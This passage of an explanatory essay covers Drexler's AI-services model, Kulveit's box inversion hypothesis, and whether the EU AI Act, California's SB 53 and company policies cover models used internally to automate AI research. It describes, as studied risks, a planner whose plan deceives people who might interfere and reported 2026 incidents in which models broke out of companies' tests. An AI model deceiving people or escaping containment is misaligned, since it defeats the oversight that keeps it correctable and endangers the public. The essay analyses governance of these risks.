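Drexler thinks people would have little reason to build such an agent, but Wei Dai suggested that many would be motivated by a chance to take over the world before the defences were ready. Shah suspected that Drexler would deny this chance existed, because an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services around it. Wei Dai answered that if agents offered so little advantage, ordinary policing and military defence would be enough and Drexler wouldn't have needed a special plan.

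Wei Dai guessed that Drexler expected a delay because AGI agents would need conceptual breakthroughs that services wouldn't. In support of this, Shah argued that existing training methods produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that nobody knew how to make them plan over the very long term. Wei Dai accepted that, but replied that nobody knew how to build most of the services either, so it was unclear why long-term planning should arrive last.

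Wei Dai also doubted that bounded services would remain harmless when combined. Suppose someone in a hurry asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer and, without inspecting the plan, passes it to machines that carry it out. The planner did a bounded job, but its plan could include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded that he had been wrong to say otherwise. He still thought the problem would be easier to deal with in a system of services, because the dangerous steps would be in a plan that people could inspect, not hidden in the planner's own aims.

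They finally agreed that the length of the delay was an important crux, and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone. Events since then favour Wei Dai's view. Language-model agents that can pursue a task for many hours have arrived while companies are still automating development, and the same general-purpose models are used for both. None of these agents is the self-directed AGI that Drexler had in mind, so some delay may remain, but nobody has spent the years since building the defences he described.

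### Turning the box inside out

Some researchers suspect that AI services and a single AGI pose largely the same dangers, but in different places. Jan Kulveit calls this the box inversion hypothesis and gives his fullest account of it in *Box inversion revisited* (2023).

The name comes from a geometric operation that takes a circle of radius 1 and moves every point along the line from the centre, so that a point at distance *d* ends up at distance 1/*d*. A point at distance ¼ moves to distance 4, and vice versa. The inside and outside change places, but any two curves that crossed before still cross.

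In the familiar picture of AI risk, a powerful AI sits in a box and people outside worry that it will break out. In the picture Kulveit associates with CAIS, people and what they value are in the box, while a growing economy of AI services presses on it from outside. He claims that most problems in one picture have a counterpart in the other, though the match isn't exact.

One pair of problems concerns concepts. A single AI is hard to steer if it thinks in terms that people don't share. Under CAIS, the corresponding difficulty is with the catalogue that matches clients' requests to available services. Part of the safety of CAIS depends on that catalogue, because an order for a service to destroy the world should alert the police. But many services may come to take inputs from other programs and send outputs to other programs, in forms that mean little to people. Kulveit gives the example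 of a firm that designs an obscure part for vacuum equipment. A government trying to stop a hostile state from building AGI might not know whether to watch that firm. The fraudster who splits his order among three suppliers exploits the same weakness.

Another pair concerns unwanted goals. Researchers have worried that training a single AI might produce a part that pursues its own aim. Competition among many services could have a similar effect, even if every service works as intended. Kulveit compares this to scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another. The total grant money stays the same, but everyone has less time for research, and anyone who stops applying loses out.

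He thinks the hardest problem in each picture is keeping powerful systems answerable to people. For a single AI, that means making it and its successors accept correction. For an economy of services, it means setting up security services like those in Drexler's plan. These could be too weak to protect people from everything else, or become strong enough to run a dictatorship. They could also develop into something that nobody understands. So even if unopposed preparation gave the defenders enough time, the defences might themselves become dangerous.

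Kulveit admits he has no satisfactory formal version of the hypothesis. Without one, the hypothesis can't show that the two arrangements are equally dangerous, and a list of matching problems may partly reflect how hard somebody looked for matches. The hypothesis is more useful for checking the claim that dividing up a general system makes its problems disappear.

The economic version of Kulveit's worry would apply even if every service did its job perfectly. Workers in developed countries receive about 60% of national income, which gives people a good deal of influence over what the economy produces. If that share fell a hundredfold, to 0.6%, as he imagines, businesses would have much less reason to supply what ordinary people want, and testing each product wouldn't reveal the problem.

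In October 2023 he guessed that most of the unaddressed risk of catastrophe came from such problems with whole economies of AI systems, and he was fairly optimistic that a company could get one roughly human-level system to do almost what the company wanted. The incidents of 2026 were failures of the older kind, in which a few companies failed to contain their models. A company that holds back a general model and sells narrow products made with it has both problems, because it must contain the model while its products spread through the economy.

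## Do laws and company safety policies cover the process or only its products?

A rule that takes effect when a company sells an AI system may never apply to a more general system that the company used to build it. For most goods, a rule about sales is enough because the main danger is to the customer, so manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing before public release doesn't adequately manage the risks of AI. The break-ins of July 2026 support that view, since they happened during the companies' own tests.

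A company can use a model for months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. A duty that began on release would not have applied to GPT-4 during those six months, and would never apply to a model that a company didn't release.

### What the EU AI Act covers

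The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, based largely on what people use them for, and another for general-purpose models. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the developer of a program that screens job applications has duties under the Act, and so does a bank that uses it. These duties apply however narrow the program is.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models depend on breadth and computing power. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission makes exceptions for plainly narrow models, such as a speech transcriber that was trained with 10^24 operations but does nothing else well.

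The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

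These duties mostly stay with whoever trained the general model. Suppose training took 3 × 10^25 operations, and a law office fine-tunes the model into a contract checker. The office takes over a provider's duties only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original computation, or 10^25 operations. A fine-tuning run of 10^21 operations would be ten thousand times smaller than that threshold. This division seems sensible because most of the checker's abilities come from the original model.

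### From training to release

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it general abilities. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations in training. Because companies plan their computing in advance, they may have to give this notice before training is complete.

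*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. During development, a company that signs the code runs fairly light evaluations, which can be automated, at points it has chosen in advance, such as whenever training reaches a certain amount of computing or more staff get access. It must also complete a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must carry out the full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

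The code also covers a model's role in building other models. Pistillo points out that it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and that it calls for companies to describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate others. Companies also commit to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

These rules work best for a model the company intends to sell. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies to notify it about models "to be placed on the EU market", and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that never planned to sell a model could therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

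The guidelines partly close this gap by treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Act can therefore cover an AI company's general model even if customers see only the narrow products it helps to build.

### Two exemptions for research

The Act has two exemptions that are easy to confuse. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system before it goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts a system built and put to use solely for scientific research and development.

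When a company uses model A to automate the development of model B, the same work is both development of B and use of A. Article 2(8) may exempt it as development of B. But if the Act covers internal use of A, the company also needs the exemption in Article 2(6), which won't apply if A also answers customers' questions or drafts the company's contracts.

Pistillo argues that the Act generally covers internal use, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reads the Act similarly. General-purpose models are harder to bring under the Act, since it applies to them only once they are on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that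 system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to do research by itself, so a company will nearly always have built it into a system first.

But Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. This weakens the argument when a model does only basic research. Pistillo reasonably replies that, in practice, exempting internal general-purpose models would leave the Act covering weaker internal systems but not the strongest ones. A court might still conclude that lawmakers had left a gap.

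The meaning of "scientific" is also uncertain. Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which regulates small experiments under controlled conditions less strictly than product development. Scientific research under that law must use less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a model to misbehave in a laboratory so that researchers can study the fault would be science, but improving the training of the company's next product would not. He acknowledges that size is a doubtful test, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but certainly science. Purpose is no more reliable, because a learning method invented out of curiosity may end up in next year's product.

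### Does the exemption protect testing?

The July break-ins have made this a practical dispute. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Its first requests to leading developers cover security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

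Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the news outlet Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it was a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. On this view, harm outside the company triggers enforcement, rather than training or release. The Commission could then punish a failure of containment but couldn't use the Act to demand better containment beforehand.

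The Act's exemption for development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this term means temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval. A test that reaches the internet by accident hardly fits that description.

The Commission has a better argument when a model is already on the market, because Article 2(8) exempts only work done before that point, and the duty to assess systemic risk lasts for the model's whole life. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the activity in its incident, so this argument doesn't work there. Scannell's objection is therefore strongest for that model, where an outside check would have been most useful.

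The Commission hasn't yet opened formal investigations. Stanciuc reports that it could do so in December or wait until January, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that position and the courts uphold it, companies will have an enforceable duty to assess risks during development.

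The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August. It can demand evaluations, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its global revenue, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A fine based on total revenue would hurt a company even if it never offered the model for sale, whereas a sales restriction would not.

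### The United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier (most advanced) models. So a California regulator, unlike the European Commission, doesn't have to show that using a model inside the company is a kind of sale.

The federal approach depends on release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described in October. On GPT-4's timetable, the government would have seen the model after it had been available internally for about five months. If a company never meant to release its model, there would be no release date to determine when the government got access.

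### Company thresholds for automated research

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of this work is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law. The frameworks of the three leading American developers all dealt with AI that can do AI research. Pistillo collected the wording they used in 2025:

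| Company | What its 2025 policy looked for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A system that can accelerate AI research, including by increasing its own capability |
| Anthropic | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company |
| Anthropic | A model that can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the growth in what training achieves |
| Google DeepMind | A model that makes AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically |
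| Google DeepMind | A model that can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities, at a comparable cost |

These thresholds depend on what a model can do, so an unreleased model can cross them. In this respect they fit Drexler's picture better than a rule about sales does. They also measure two different things, since a model might replace junior researchers without speeding up progress much if experiments still have to wait for computing power. Google's staff, for example, use AI widely without a significant overall speed-up.

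Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build AI that can automate research, an ability that their own policies treat as a warning sign. Anthropic judged in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't fully automate an entry-level research job, but that models with very good supporting software might not be far from doing so. OpenAI had set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

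A threshold is only useful if something happens when a model crosses it. Under the EU code, a company's framework must describe the safety and security measures that each risk level would require. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has already reached. These requirements make it harder for a company to change its plans quietly, but the company still chooses the levels and runs most of the tests.

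### Proposals for governing internal use

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that develop them. Later work has tried to identify what a regulator would need to know about these systems.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three ways internal use of a model differs from release. The model may be set up differently, since companies often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. It may have wider access, since an internal research system might run code on the company's servers and change its production systems, which a public chatbot can't do, and might direct other AI systems with little human oversight. It may also do different work, such as developing the next model. Even a good safety test of the public version might therefore reveal little about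 the safety of the internal one.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report what their internal models can do, how they use them, what safety measures they have taken, and how they govern the work. Information about use is probably the most important of these, because the same model is much less worrying when it drafts emails than when it rewrites the code that trains its successor, and a list of its abilities would not show which it was doing.

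### The case against regulating development

Rules about development could burden people who have no product. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the AI Act already poses this risk, despite the EU's commitment not to interfere with science. Researchers usually publish their models and code alongside their papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and the Act may make them liable for what they publish.

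Thresholds can exempt most universities. In setting the 10^23 figure, the European Commission disregarded several smaller models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, because it didn't think the Act should cover such models. A high threshold helps a large company less, which might run thousands of experiments that never lead to anything. Light automatic checks are a reasonable compromise there, since fully assessing every experiment would be expensive and mostly involve examining failures.

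Companies also have more to lose by describing how they develop AI than by describing what they sell, because rivals can study a released model but can't see the training methods. To address this, the EU code requires each company to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework, which the office must keep confidential. This protects trade secrets but prevents outside researchers from checking the company's reasoning, so the public has to rely on the AI Office to do its job well.

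The most basic objection is that nobody can say exactly where development begins. A developer plans and runs experiments, carries out the main training run, and refines the model. Pistillo says it is unclear which of these stages Article 2(8) exempts. The Commission chose the main training run as the starting point, which gives companies a definite date but leaves out the earlier search for better algorithms, a large part of what Drexler expected AI to automate.

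Using a model can also be part of developing it. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve uses the company's Gemini models, and it has made training those models more efficient. A rule that applies only after development ends would be hard to apply in such a case.

A regulator could avoid the problem by tying duties to what a system has access to. A company might have to do a full assessment before letting a model run code on its servers or reach the internet, at any stage of development. The EU code already lets companies base their lighter checks on changes in access, so this would strengthen an existing idea.

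### Two cases

The rules apply differently to a narrow product than to a general model on sale. Suppose the quarry's supplier is now a large AI company. It trains a general model with 3 × 10^25 operations, never releases it, and uses it to build bearing detectors that it sells in Europe. A rival trains a similar model and sells access to it.

| Rule | What triggers it | Unreleased model that builds detectors | Model on sale |
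|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Learning that a model meant for the EU market will pass 10^25 operations | Arguable | Yes, possibly during training |
| EU AI Act, other duties for general-purpose models | Release, or internal use that is essential to a product or affects people's rights | Yes, if its work is essential | Yes |
| EU code of practice, if signed | Points during development for light checks, and release for a full assessment | Depends on whether the Act applies | Yes |
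| SB 53, internal use | A large developer's internal use of a frontier model | Yes | Yes, if the company also uses it internally |
| US executive order | Planned release | No | Yes, but voluntary |
| Company policies of 2025 | Ability to accelerate or automate AI research | Yes, if it has the ability | Yes, if it has the ability |

The rival's case is simple, while the supplier's depends mainly on the word "essential" in the Commission's guidelines. If the model interprets the quarry's request, writes the training code and tests the detector, the supplier could hardly claim that it would manage without the model. If engineers do those jobs and the model only tidies their code, the claim would be believable. The more a company automates development, the harder it is to keep the model outside the Act.

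The detector isn't a general-purpose model, so those duties can apply to the supplier only because of the model that built it. If the supplier used that model only to look for better learning algorithms, the link to a product would be much weaker. Drexler thought such basic research needed less oversight than applications, and EU law is least clear about this research.

A third company might build the kind of process that Drexler originally described, with no large general model in it. By his calculation, 10,000 small specialists could take as much computation to train as one large model. If the large model took 10^26 operations, each small one would take 10^22. That is a tenth of the Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model and a thousandth of the threshold for systemic risk.

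Together, the small models might be able to build a system for almost any task, but none would count as general-purpose. Under the EU code, companies are expected to consider the other software around a model, but only if the model already poses systemic risk. A company policy based on the ability to automate research could cover the whole collection if the company tested the models together as well as individually.
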